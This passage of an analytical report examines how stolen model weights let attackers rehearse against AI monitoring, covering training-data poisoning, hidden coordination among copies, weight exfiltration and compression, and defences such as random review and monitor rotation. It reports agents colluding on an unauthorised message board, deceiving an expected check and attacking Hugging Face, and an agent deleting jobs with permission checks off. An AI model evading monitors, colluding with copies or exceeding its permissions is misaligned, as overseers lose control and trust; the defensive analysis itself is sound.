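
Someone who plants material in the developer's training data is trying to change the model's weights, w, instead of its input, x. If this succeeds, the input need not contain the plan when the model acts, so the monitor can look for the plan only in the model's reasoning and actions. Anthropic expects its pre-release tests to have particular difficulty finding narrow harmful behaviour deliberately trained into a model. It relies partly on records of real internal use to find such behaviour.

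Anthropic expected its monitoring to work less well against planted data from someone with inside knowledge, because the monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". Such data could contain detailed instructions on which actions to take and how to coordinate them. A model that had learned those instructions could get past the protections more competently than one that had become hostile by accident.

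Anthropic's view that such an attack was very unlikely is a judgement about what adversaries want. A theft would be a reason to revisit it, because someone who steals weights to rehearse has already gone to great trouble to attack Anthropic. Rehearsal could also produce the kind of detailed instructions that Anthropic described.

Planting examples in the later model's training data would still be difficult. Anthropic considered how Mythos Preview might tamper with the training data of its successors, and an outsider would face much the same problem. The attacker needs enough planted data to change the later model's behaviour, but each example must look innocent and the total amount of suspicious material must stay small. Changing behaviour in one narrow situation takes less data, but that situation then has to arise in real use and not in the developer's tests. Anthropic runs automatic filters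 over much but not all of its training data, and staff regularly check samples. It expects to catch most attempts to add blatantly harmful examples to the later stages of training, but doesn't treat this as enough to rule out the risk.

The delay also makes the thief's plan less likely to work. The thief practised on an existing model, but the planted data affects one that the developer has yet to train. By the time the new model is in use, the developer may also have changed the monitoring. If there is an independent 10% chance each month of a change that breaks the plan, the plan has a 28% chance of still working after a year.

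### How far a plan could spread

Some harms require many copies of the monitored model to work together, so a plan that reaches one copy has to spread to others. Anthropic's February report has a section on the limits to this spread, and the April report explains the reasoning in detail. The April report covers both unusual text that causes copies to misbehave and complex plans that tell different copies what to do and how to signal to each other.

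According to this argument, the copies can pass on such information only through text, such as code and internal messages. Either the automated monitor or employees in the course of their work read much of that text. The problem can arise even within one long session. When a session becomes too long for the model to process at once, software condenses the earlier part, and a complex plan might have to survive this in a form that a monitor could read. Anthropic also thought that a model's first attempt to pass on a plan would probably go wrong. The plan might spread too little to do harm but still be noticed, or it might spread and cause obvious misbehaviour.

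Anthropic recognised that copies might write text that people can't interpret, or find a channel that nobody monitors. It considered the remaining risk low for Mythos Preview, partly because the model did not seem to encode its reasoning during training. Recent models also often struggle to invent complex ciphers that a monitor can't read.

The argument that people or monitors would notice a plan as it spreads is strong when the plan has to reach many copies of the model, as in Anthropic's example of harmful information reaching hundreds of copies. If each copy that receives the plan adds an independent 1% chance that a person or monitor recognises it, the chance of detection is about 95% for 300 copies. If the thief needs only one copy, the chance is 1%. Anthropic also limits its claim to attacks that take days and to damage that people can repair.

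A short message is harder to recognise than a long plan. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of being recognised, the chance that at least one of 300 copies is recognised is about 26%. The true chance may be lower, because a monitor that misses one copy may miss every identical one.

Shared weights could make messages shorter. If two copies would generate the same 100 plans in the same order, seven bits would be enough to identify one plan, since 2^7 is 128. In practice the two copies have different inputs and their outputs vary by chance, so their lists would probably not match. More importantly, the inside copy's weights don't contain what the outside copy learned during rehearsal, such as which plans failed or what the thief has discovered about the monitor. If the plan depends on such details, the message has to include them, which makes it longer.

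Anthropic considered whether copies of Mythos Preview could plan out of sight by exchanging ideas on the open internet. It doubted that the model was careful and strategic enough to find ways past the company's internal measures like this. It also noted that few customers had access to the model, and that a plan brought back into the company would face the same monitoring as one that began there. After a theft, a returning plan would still face that monitoring. But the doubt about the model's competence is less reassuring, because people could do much of the planning and the model inside the company might only have to follow it.

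### Coordination among OpenAI's agents

An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can coordinate on a large scale over an unauthorised channel. The agents were running in OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability, and nobody had stolen any weights. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research colleague investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

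Agents often seemed to understand very short messages at once, even when these appeared to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have shared context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding material, so a human reviewer who came across one might not have understood it.

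But the agents also had to send each other a great deal of detail. The investigators identified about 6,000 files, each split into hundreds or thousands of separate entries on the board. One agent asked an earlier agent with the same task for its notes, and the earlier agent replied with a file of its findings. About 95% of the agents ran on a single internal model, so most of them had the same weights, but they still needed messages to learn what the others had found. A thief who wanted to send this much detail to a monitored model would have to hide far more text than a short instruction.

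The agents coordinated but still made a shared mistake. They put much of their effort into deception aimed at a check on their records that they believed OpenAI would run, but the investigators believe OpenAI never ran it. The agents could just as easily have shared false beliefs about a monitor.

The incident involved more copies than the hundreds in Anthropic's example, but it doesn't directly test Anthropic's expectation. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation, which Anthropic's own automated monitoring mostly did not cover in April. The counts are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that made mistakes when analysing the records. Even so, a developer can't assume that copies are isolated just because it never gave them a way to communicate.

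### Copies that make the same choice unaided

Copies may also act alike without exchanging anything. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July. The agents in the new tests started on 7 July, and by the next day some were communicating again. About five hours later, another agent set up what became the main board without knowing about the one already in use. Wiping the messages had not removed whatever made agents likely to start sending them. Similar weights may not be the whole explanation, because the agents also had similar tasks and tools.

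Two copies of the model in the same situation are more likely to make the same choice when one option is much more likely than the rest. If the model is equally likely to choose any of 100 options, the copies will match 1% of the time. If it chooses one option 70% of the time and spreads the rest evenly, they will match about 49% of the time. A thief can find that option by running the stolen copy repeatedly, and can then predict the monitored model's choice correctly 70% of the time without contacting it.

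The developer can also use the weights to predict what the model will do, and its predictions should be better than the thief's because it knows the real inputs. A plan that the model would choose by itself also doesn't depend on rehearsal. If practice shows that only the model's hundredth choice would work, the monitored model doesn't have that result and will probably try its first choice. An attacker who can't send the result to the model can only look for situations in which its usual choice suits him, then wait for one to arise or try to bring it about.

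Anthropic distinguishes between a model that pursues one harmful aim consistently and a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts. Copies with a consistent aim might cooperate across sessions, with some taking small steps that help others act later. Anthropic thinks copies that misbehave only in certain contexts could cooperate this way only if they controlled what later copies read, or if the same trigger appeared in many places. thezvi gives less weight to the distinction. He points out that the context could be that the model is confident it isn't in a test, or that it has a lot to gain. Many copies could be in that position at the same time without communicating.

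This would also undermine Anthropic's assumption that a model decides roughly independently whether to attack at each opportunity. If 100 copies act on the same trigger and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one about 99.4% of the time. But if they all act within a few minutes and the monitor reads their records an hour later, the developer cannot use the first catch to stop the rest.

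## How likely theft is, and whether the developer would notice

This rehearsal is possible only if someone outside the developer's control has the weights. A developer that bases its safety argument on oversight without mentioning theft is assuming that nobody does. The public evidence doesn't show how probable that is, but it suggests which kinds of thief a developer can expect to keep out.

### Five levels of attacker

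The usual scale for this comes from RAND (2024), whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from government and AI companies. It has five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise them roughly as follows:

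| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Strength of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Likely |
| 2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Likely, for most attempts |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Likely |
| 4 | The most capable hacking institutions, in their standard operations | Likely, for most attempts |
| 5 | The same institutions, in their top-priority operations | Plausible, for most attempts |

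A developer can't use a level directly in a calculation, because it is defined by the word "likely" rather than a number. A level also describes how a system fares against a single attacker, and a valuable model may attract several. If ten groups each have an independent 2% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 18%.

RAND thinks weights are easier to protect than a model's design or training data, because they are very large and few uses require anyone to read all of them. But many models have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. Once a thief has the weights, he needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND notes he might be able to infer from the weights.

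No developer in the sources here claims to have reached level 5. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what level 5 would require. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from leading AI companies. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to spend, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades.

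Under the draft, the developer would keep the weights in enclaves, which are isolated sections of a network with no connection to the outside world. Only code that the developer had tested and signed could run in an enclave. A physical limit on how fast data could leave would slow a thief even if every other defence had failed. The buildings would follow American government rules for rooms that hold classified information, and two people would have to approve critical operations on the weights.

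The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, though no company has to use it. The first draft focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues say current AI chips still lack some of the protections they want, and they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They count a model that copies itself out as a kind of insider threat, but the draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

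The draft also covers a network for development and internal use. If the developer sells access to the same model, another copy of its weights has to run on machines that exchange data with customers. A thief can rehearse with whichever copy is easier to reach, since either will behave like the monitored model. How well the argument about the monitored model withstands rehearsal therefore depends on the security of the least protected copy of its weights.

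### What developers claim

In its April report, Anthropic says it designed its protections to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It excluded the most capable states and well-placed insiders. Level 3 on RAND's scale is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic is claiming less than the scale might suggest. The insiders it excluded are also those with the shortest route to the weights.

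Anthropic lists barriers for everyone else. Employees' devices run only approved software, staff log in with hardware keys that don't work on fake login pages, and technical rules stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's control. A central system searches logs for unusual activity. These controls could stop or reveal many thefts, but the report doesn't estimate how often they would.

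OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes similar measures, including encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logging, staff screening and outside testing. It doesn't specify which attackers these measures are meant to stop, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI thinks it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. This suggests that neither company could count on stopping state-backed hackers from stealing its models. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and cooperation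 with government, and OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported response.

Two anonymous sources are thin evidence for an exact level. But the report agrees with what Anthropic had already said about states, so there is reason to doubt protection against them even without the report. At present a developer can reasonably assume, though not with certainty, that an ordinary criminal doesn't have its weights. It has much less reason to assume this about a capable state or a trusted employee, the holders best placed to build a good replica.

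### The public record

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaks became public, so the developers knew about them.

A thief who wants to practise attacks on a stolen model has good reason not to publish it. The public record is therefore better evidence about leaks that end up online than about thefts kept secret, and it would look much the same whether several groups had quietly stolen a leading model or none had.

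Companies that host models for others are another possible source of stolen weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, describes two break-ins in autumn 2026 affecting a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first, intruders used the company's own credentials to enter customers' accounts, and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. In the second, someone broke into a cloud provider that housed the company's servers and got tens of thousands of files. UNN doesn't report that anyone took a leading developer's weights, but the second break-in shows that an intruder can reach a company's files through a supplier, whatever the company's own defences.

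In April 2026, US senators sent identical letters to nine AI companies, asking them to answer nine questions by 20 May, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). In one question, they asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights or related assets. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), the senators also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and had policies for telling the government about security threats.

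In the autumn, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, went further and asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, reports that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Full answers would be valuable because they would include failed attempts, which indicate how often people try, but they would still omit attempts that nobody noticed.

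### Copying answers instead of weights

Much of the public argument about "model theft" concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a proposed law aimed at this practice, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but neither this finding nor the bill means that anyone has those models' weights.

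The difference matters for rehearsal because a distilled model has its own weights, so its probability of giving a particular answer to a given input only approximates the original's. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the model they imitate. A distilled model may also refuse a plan that the original would carry out, or carry out one that the original would refuse.

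For an attacker, this adds another source of false passes. Suppose a plan that the replica monitor missed has a 91% chance of getting past the real monitor. If the original model would carry out only 80% of the plans that the distilled model is willing to carry out, the chance of success falls to about 73%. The replica would still be useful, so a developer can't dismiss distillation just because the copy is inexact.

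But distillation is easier to notice, because it requires sending the developer's service a great many questions, which the service can record. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect it. A large distillation campaign is therefore a reason to watch for attackers with a rough replica of the model. Stealing the weights could give attackers an exact copy and leave much less evidence.

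### How long the copying takes

The larger the weights, the longer a limit on outgoing data delays their theft. If they take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. If the thief can compress them tenfold, it takes about 2.3 days.

| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | Compressed tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
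| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 23 days |

The delay helps only if someone might notice the theft before it finishes. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day, p, so the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed after T days is (1 − p)^T. With p = 5%, he has about a 30% chance of finishing unnoticed if the theft takes 23 days and about an 89% chance if it takes 2.3 days. Compression therefore weakens the protection by making T smaller. The same arithmetic applies to repeated live attempts.

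Brown and colleagues claim that a thief who doesn't need to run the model in its compressed form could compress its weights by a factor of 16 to 100, enough to cut some thefts from months to days. Ordinary compression has to leave the model usable at once, but a thief can accept more damage because he can repair the model with extra training after the theft.

Its main tests support the lower end of that range better than the upper end. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it by training it on about a billion fragments of text, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train it originally. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell by 1.6%. If the original used 16 bits per weight, the compressed model was about 14 times smaller, a little less than the 16 times the paper reports. They also tested a model with 7 billion weights. The suggested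 reduction of 160 times for a model with 70 billion weights is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on tests of a repaired model.

The experiments don't show how well a multi-terabyte model would survive compression. Larger models seemed easier to compress, which is bad for developers if the trend continues.

Compression makes a stolen model less useful for rehearsal, a drawback Brown and colleagues don't discuss. Like any retrained copy, the repaired model no longer matches the original exactly. It may get nearly the same exam score but differ in which plans it refuses or how openly it reasons about them. A thief who wants the model's abilities can accept this, but one who wants an accurate replica has a reason to take the full 23 days. He might instead take the compressed copy first and accept more false passes.

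A developer that serves customers can't set its limit on outgoing data as low as it likes. Rinberg and colleagues say that companies running models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. If legitimate answers alone total 500 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use all of that capacity could take 2 terabytes in four days. A limit on outgoing data also doesn't stop an insider from carrying a storage device out of the building, a case that Brown and colleagues leave out.

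### Checking what leaves the server

Rinberg and colleagues studied how to detect someone who has taken over a server and hides stolen data in the model's ordinary answers. A model chooses its words using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. In their defence, the developer fixes the seed, so a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether the answer is the one the model should have given.

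The check can't require a perfect match, because rounding differences between machines sometimes change a word in an honest answer. So the researchers measured how likely each honest difference was and calculated how much data a thief could still hide among them. On one model with 30 billion weights, the method cut that amount to less than 0.5% of what a thief could otherwise hide. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

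That would be a large gain, since the developer might have retired the model before the thief finished. But if the thief could compress the weights by a factor of 16, the 200 days would fall to about 12 or 13, and with a factor of 100 they would fall to two. The two results come from different papers and small models, so they show only that a developer should allow for compression before relying on the 200 days.

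The number of false alarms is also uncertain. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second, and staff could carefully investigate only the smaller number.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) later dealt with this problem, in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, by collecting evidence over many answers. They found that, depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer, by more than 1 if the answer contains a kind of mismatch that is rare in honest traffic and by less than 1 otherwise. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 200.

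For honest traffic, the score doesn't rise on average. By a standard result in probability, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is therefore at most 0.5% (1 in 200), however long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 0.5% for error in measuring what honest traffic looks like, so the total chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and servers stay similar to those used for that measurement.

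The monitor caught the simpler of two simulated thieves in all 1,000 runs on each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The other thief was better informed and leaked more slowly. The researchers tested him at three leak rates on each model, which made twelve cases. Within 250 answers, the monitor caught him in every run in three cases, in some runs in another three, and in none in the remaining six. The runs reused a limited set of recorded answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate attacks would be.

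Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that slow leaks are less worrying for weights than for small secrets. A monitor's instructions might fill 10 kilobytes, while the weights fill 2 terabytes, 200 million times as much. A leak that would take 200 days to move the weights could move the instructions in about a tenth of a second. Defences that rely on the weights' size therefore don't protect secrets about the monitoring. If the compromised server also runs the monitor, a thief who has already got the weights elsewhere could steal the instructions this way and use them to improve his replica.

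An Anthropic employee co-wrote both papers, but neither says that the company uses these methods on its own models. The methods also monitor only the model's answers, so they would miss a thief who copied the weights from a backup, for instance.

### A theft that nobody notices

A developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen, because copying leaves the originals in place and the monitored model keeps working as before. If the developer learns of the theft, it can change its monitoring and stop relying on its old catch rates. An unnoticed theft is worse for oversight, even if the thief takes the same files, because the developer will keep using its old safety argument while the thief practises attacks on the monitoring.

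A developer that has noticed no theft can take some reassurance from that, but how much depends on how likely it would be to notice one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has copied its weights, and that it would notice half of such thefts. If it has noticed nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If it would notice only one theft in five, the chance is still about 8%.

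Even a 5% chance of an unnoticed theft can more than double an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier examples, an attacker without a copy had a 1% chance of success, and one with a flawed replica had 34%. A developer that assumes no theft will put the attacker's chance of success at 1%. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker has the flawed replica, the figure is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 34%, or about 2.7%. With a perfect replica, it is about 5.9%. With the flawed replica, stolen copies account for more than half of the attacker's overall chance of success once the chance of an unnoticed theft exceeds about 3%.

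These sums treat all attackers as equally likely to have the weights. An attacker determined enough to steal them is probably more likely to use them against the developer, so the true figure could be higher. But many thieves would have no interest in the monitored model.

Discovering a theft late can still help if it happens before the thief's live attempt, because the developer can change the monitoring he practised against. Noticing a week later wouldn't stop him from practising, though, since he could test thousands of plans in a day at the speed assumed earlier. Brown and colleagues consider a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that identifies their source, the most promising of the defences they studied because it is cheap and fairly robust. A watermark is less useful here because it works only once the developer gets hold of a suspected copy, and a thief who rehearses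 in private may never let one out.

### What developers have to report

Outsiders who rely on a developer's safety argument may need to know about a theft too. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as enacted in 2025, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Practising attacks on stolen weights injures nobody, so the developer might not have to report the theft until a live attack had already done harm.

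Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's 2025 text lists the removal of model weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, and developers who sign it should make a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

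OpenAI says it will determine whether it must report each incident and meet the required deadlines. For models under the EU's rules, it also promises to update its published risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". If that basis is a monitor that attackers could previously test only where the developer could see them, theft of the weights would provide such grounds, even if no one had been hurt yet.

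## Keeping oversight useful after a theft

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. The modern form of this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A key is short and easy to replace, so an army that loses one can issue another and keep using the same cipher.

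AI monitoring doesn't meet Kerckhoffs's principle yet. Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on attackers not knowing how it worked, and a developer may not notice a theft in time to redesign its monitoring. A system that met the principle would need something to serve as the key. The thief must not get this key along with the weights or discover it by practising on them, and the developer must be able to change it easily.

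The random choice of which actions to check is the hardest part of monitoring to steal, because the developer can make it after the model has acted. Keeping the monitor's weights and instructions secret helps less, because a thief doesn't need an exact copy of them to practise attacks.

### Random checks by people

Suppose people review a random 5% of the model's actions and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they review. They have a 4% chance (0.05 × 0.8) of catching any particular harmful action. If a plan needs 20 harmful actions and the chances are independent, they have about a 56% chance (1 − 0.96^20) of catching at least one.

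Stealing the weights doesn't change the 5%, but the thief can use them to practise and look for a plan whose steps seem innocent, which can lower the 80%. The table shows the chance of catching at least one of 20 harmful actions.

| Share of actions reviewed | Reviewers recognise 80% | Reviewers recognise 40% | Reviewers recognise 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 97% | 81% | 33% |
| 5% | 56% | 33% | 9.5% |
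| 0.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Even the 10% column may be too optimistic, because reviewers may always miss certain kinds of plan. A thief who finds one of these can use it without being caught, even if people review every action. Choosing at random which actions to check keeps the thief from predicting the checks, but not from learning what reviewers overlook.

One remedy is to ask the employee who set the task whether they expected the action. The thief would have trouble imitating that employee, who knows things about the work that a stranger reading the record doesn't.

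Review mainly requires people's time. If agents take 100,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing 5% of them takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working full time. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 records a week.

Software can check a much larger sample. In April, one of Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the consequential actions taken by its most common kinds of agent, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything. Sampling 25% of actions can reach a larger share of sessions, because most sessions contain many actions. If a session has ten consequential actions, the monitor reads at least one about 94% of the time, along with the input that led to it. Reading actions in context can help detect attacks. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic caught several attacks made through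 customers' compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests.

A random sample also needs a complete list to draw from. The same blog post describes an Anthropic employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor covered by the automated monitoring that reviews activity afterwards. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a record. No sampling rate would have helped, because the actions weren't logged.

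Checks after the event can't undo irreversible harm. A plan that needs only one harmful action also gets past the 5% review 96% of the time.

### Monitors kept apart from the model

A monitor that runs on a separate model is harder for a thief to imitate, but how much harder depends on where the developer keeps that model's weights.

In the earlier comparison, a plan that passed the thief's replica had an 83% chance of working when the model monitored its own copies, and 29% when an older, separate model did the monitoring. If the thief also steals the separate monitor and can imitate it as accurately as the same-model one, his chance rises to about 95%, because the older monitor has more gaps for him to find. If a thief who gets the first set of weights has a 10% chance of also getting the second, his overall chance of success is about 36%. If both sets are behind the same controls and he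 has an 80% chance of also getting the second, his overall chance is about 82%. That is almost the same as when the model monitored its own copies, so the developer gains very little by using the weaker monitor.

So the developer needs to keep the two sets of weights on different systems, with different administrators and different people approving access. This takes staff time and makes the monitor harder to maintain. Separation also can't protect a monitor whose weights are already public or held by another company.

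The developer also has to avoid training the monitored model to evade the monitor, because a thief could then learn from the stolen weights what the monitor looks for. When Anthropic built a classifier for its higher-risk training environments in the summer of 2026, it modified the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier.

A developer could run a strong monitor based on the same model alongside a weaker, separate one, and investigate anything either flags. Without a theft, this catches at least as much as the stronger monitor alone. After a theft, the thief still has to guess how the separate one behaves. The drawbacks are extra computing and more false alarms.

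### Changing the monitoring

If the developer changes the monitor's instructions, thresholds or underlying model after a suspected theft, the thief's replica goes out of date. If each change independently stops half of his prepared plans, only an eighth still work after three changes. He can rebuild the replica, but first he has to learn that something has changed and what it was.

Some changes to the monitor will do much less than this. The METR tester's best strategy, for example, got past both versions of Anthropic's monitor. Changing the monitor doesn't help if the new version has the same weakness, so the developer has to know the monitor's worst weaknesses before it can tell which changes are worth making.

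Every change also needs testing, because it could make the monitor worse at catching something else, and because the old catch rate doesn't apply to the new version. If a developer changes its monitor every month but tests it only once a year, the catch rate it quotes will usually be for an older version.

Changing the monitoring regularly, instead of waiting for a suspected theft, protects against thefts that nobody notices as well. The changes needn't all be large, and they also give an unaided model less time to learn how the monitor behaves.

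The old monitor may still be useful after the change. The developer can run both versions for a while and look for actions that the old one rates as unusually innocent and the new one flags. A plan refined against the old monitor would tend to show this pattern. Some ordinary actions would show it too, because the new version rates them more or less accurately than the old one, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but not proof of rehearsal.

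### Replacing the stolen model

If the developer replaces the stolen model, its successor may refuse a plan that the old model would have carried out, or carry it out differently and attract attention. If the successor would carry out only half of the thief's plans, a plan with a 91% chance of working against the old model would have about a 46% chance against the successor.

Replacing the stolen model does not fix gaps in the monitor, and an insider who acts directly may not need the model. Training a new leading model is also slow and expensive. Lightly retraining the stolen one is cheaper but may leave most of its behaviour unchanged.

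A developer trusts a model partly because of its record from before the theft. The more a replacement differs from the stolen model, the less the thief's practice helps against it, but less of that record applies to it too. A very different replacement makes the practice obsolete and starts with almost no record.

For the most sensitive work, the developer might switch temporarily to an older model that the thief doesn't have. The older model would be less capable but would have a long track record. This works only if its weights weren't on the same servers as the stolen ones.

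### Limits on what the model can do

Hard limits depend less on secrecy than the other defences here do. A model that has no route to the internet can't send anything there, however well someone has rehearsed the attempt. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with AI and security experts, who ranked detailed permission rules for AI agents third in importance among the areas they considered.

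OpenAI tightened such limits after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. The company now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and it designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

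Requiring two barriers to fail instead of one can greatly reduce the risk. If each fails 2% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail only 0.04% of the time. But if a single configuration mistake can disable both, they could fail together close to 2% of the time.

When Anthropic reviewed evaluations that ran inside its own sandboxing software, it found that models had used various misconfigurations, but this had not compromised any systems outside the sandbox. It moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and began asking unreleased models to try to escape, so that it could fix the weaknesses they found. Old instructions had also turned off a permission check on the agents that deleted computing jobs.

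Limits on an agent's permissions also restrict useful work. An agent that writes code for a company must be able to change code, and permission limits can't distinguish a careless experiment from a deliberately bad one. Limits are most useful against harms that involve a distinct act, such as copying weights out, and least useful against sabotage through poor work.

### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

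OpenAI also expanded its monitoring in August. In the first stage, activation classifiers read the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

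The requirement covers all reinforcement learning (training on tasks with scored results) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though the share varies a lot between workloads. If those models keep 1,000 chips busy, monitoring needs about 200 more. According to a spokesperson cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the estimate reflects internal research, so it may be a poor guide to the computing needed to monitor customers' use.

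OpenAI's research was also delayed. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At the time of the statement, its largest planned run was still on hold and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

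OpenAI doesn't present these measures as a defence against stolen weights, but they would matter after a theft. A thief can reproduce the model's internal activity exactly for any input he knows, but the detectors that read this activity are separate from the model. They could therefore serve as a secret key, which has to be easy to replace. They are probably far smaller than the model, so OpenAI may be able to retrain and replace them with little compute. It is unknown how well a thief could imitate them with detectors of his own.

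The response times are a weaker point, because two periods of 30 minutes make an hour and a rehearsed plan could finish well before that. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called for safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

### Rehearsal by the defender

A developer can test how well its monitoring would work against a thief by having a red team practise attacks, as a thief would, on a private copy of the whole system. It gives the team the weights, the monitor's instructions and thresholds, realistic records of internal work and plenty of computing time. The developer then uses the team's best plans to measure how often the monitor catches a prepared attacker.

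The monitor's catch rate against the red team's best plan may be much lower than its rate in ordinary tests. Suppose it catches 90% of typical attacks but only 20% of attempts that use the best plan. Over three independent attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one typical attack, but only about a 49% chance of catching at least one attempt that uses the best plan. A safety argument that covers theft should use the 49% figure, though 99.9% is still right for a model acting without help.

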